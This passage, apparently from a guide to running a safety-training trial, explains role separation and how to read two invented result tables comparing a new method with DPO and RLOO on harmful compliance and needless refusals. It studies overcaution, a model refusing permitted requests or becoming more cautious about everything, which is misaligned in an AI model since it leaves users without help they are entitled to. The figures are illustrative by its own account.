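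| Arbiter | A researcher whom every advocate accepts | Disputes and changes to the plan | Test results, until the analysis is final |

The operator carries out every official run, including tuning runs, so no advocate can secretly add a 28th run. A small team can combine some of these roles, but the person who holds the key should never be the analyst.

### Two possible results

The table gives two invented sets of results for the middle band, with 97.5% confidence intervals. Each figure is the new method's rate minus the comparator's, in percentage points, so a negative number means the new method did better.

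| Outcome and comparator | First result | Second result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance, DPO | −3.1 (−4.6 to −1.6) | −3.5 (−5.0 to −2.0) |
| Harmful compliance, RLOO | −0.6 (−2.1 to 0.9) | −2.4 (−3.9 to −0.9) |
| Needless refusals, DPO | 0.3 (−1.2 to 1.8) | 1.4 (−0.1 to 2.9) |
| Needless refusals, RLOO | 0.1 (−1.4 to 1.6) | 1.1 (−0.4 to 2.6) |

With the first result, the team can say that the new method reduced harmful compliance more than DPO did on these four models, and that any increase in needless refusals was below the 2-point margin. They can't say that it beat RLOO, which is what they hoped to show. They also can't say that the two are equivalent, because the new method might be as much as 2.1 points better. The interval suggests that it is at most 0.9 points worse than RLOO, at a quarter of the training cost. That could be the trial's most useful finding, but the plan had no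 non-inferiority margin for harmful compliance, so the team should label it exploratory.

The average could also hide a difference between model families. If the lead over DPO were 5.1 points in one family and 1.1 in the other, the 4-point gap would be more than three standard errors. The abstract should then include both figures, since someone using the second family would gain much less.

The second result looks better on the primary outcome, because the new method beats both comparators. But it fails the refusal test against both, since the intervals extend past 2 points. The authors can say that the method made the model help with fewer harmful requests, but not whether it caused more needless refusals, because both intervals also include zero. The model may have become more cautious about everything, which a user could get from DPO with different settings.

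The low KL band might help explain the second result. If the new method still has lower harmful compliance than DPO there, and no more needless refusals, a weaker dose may be better. That band has only four final runs per arm, so this finding would be a reason to register a second trial with the low band as primary, using new seeds and test requests.
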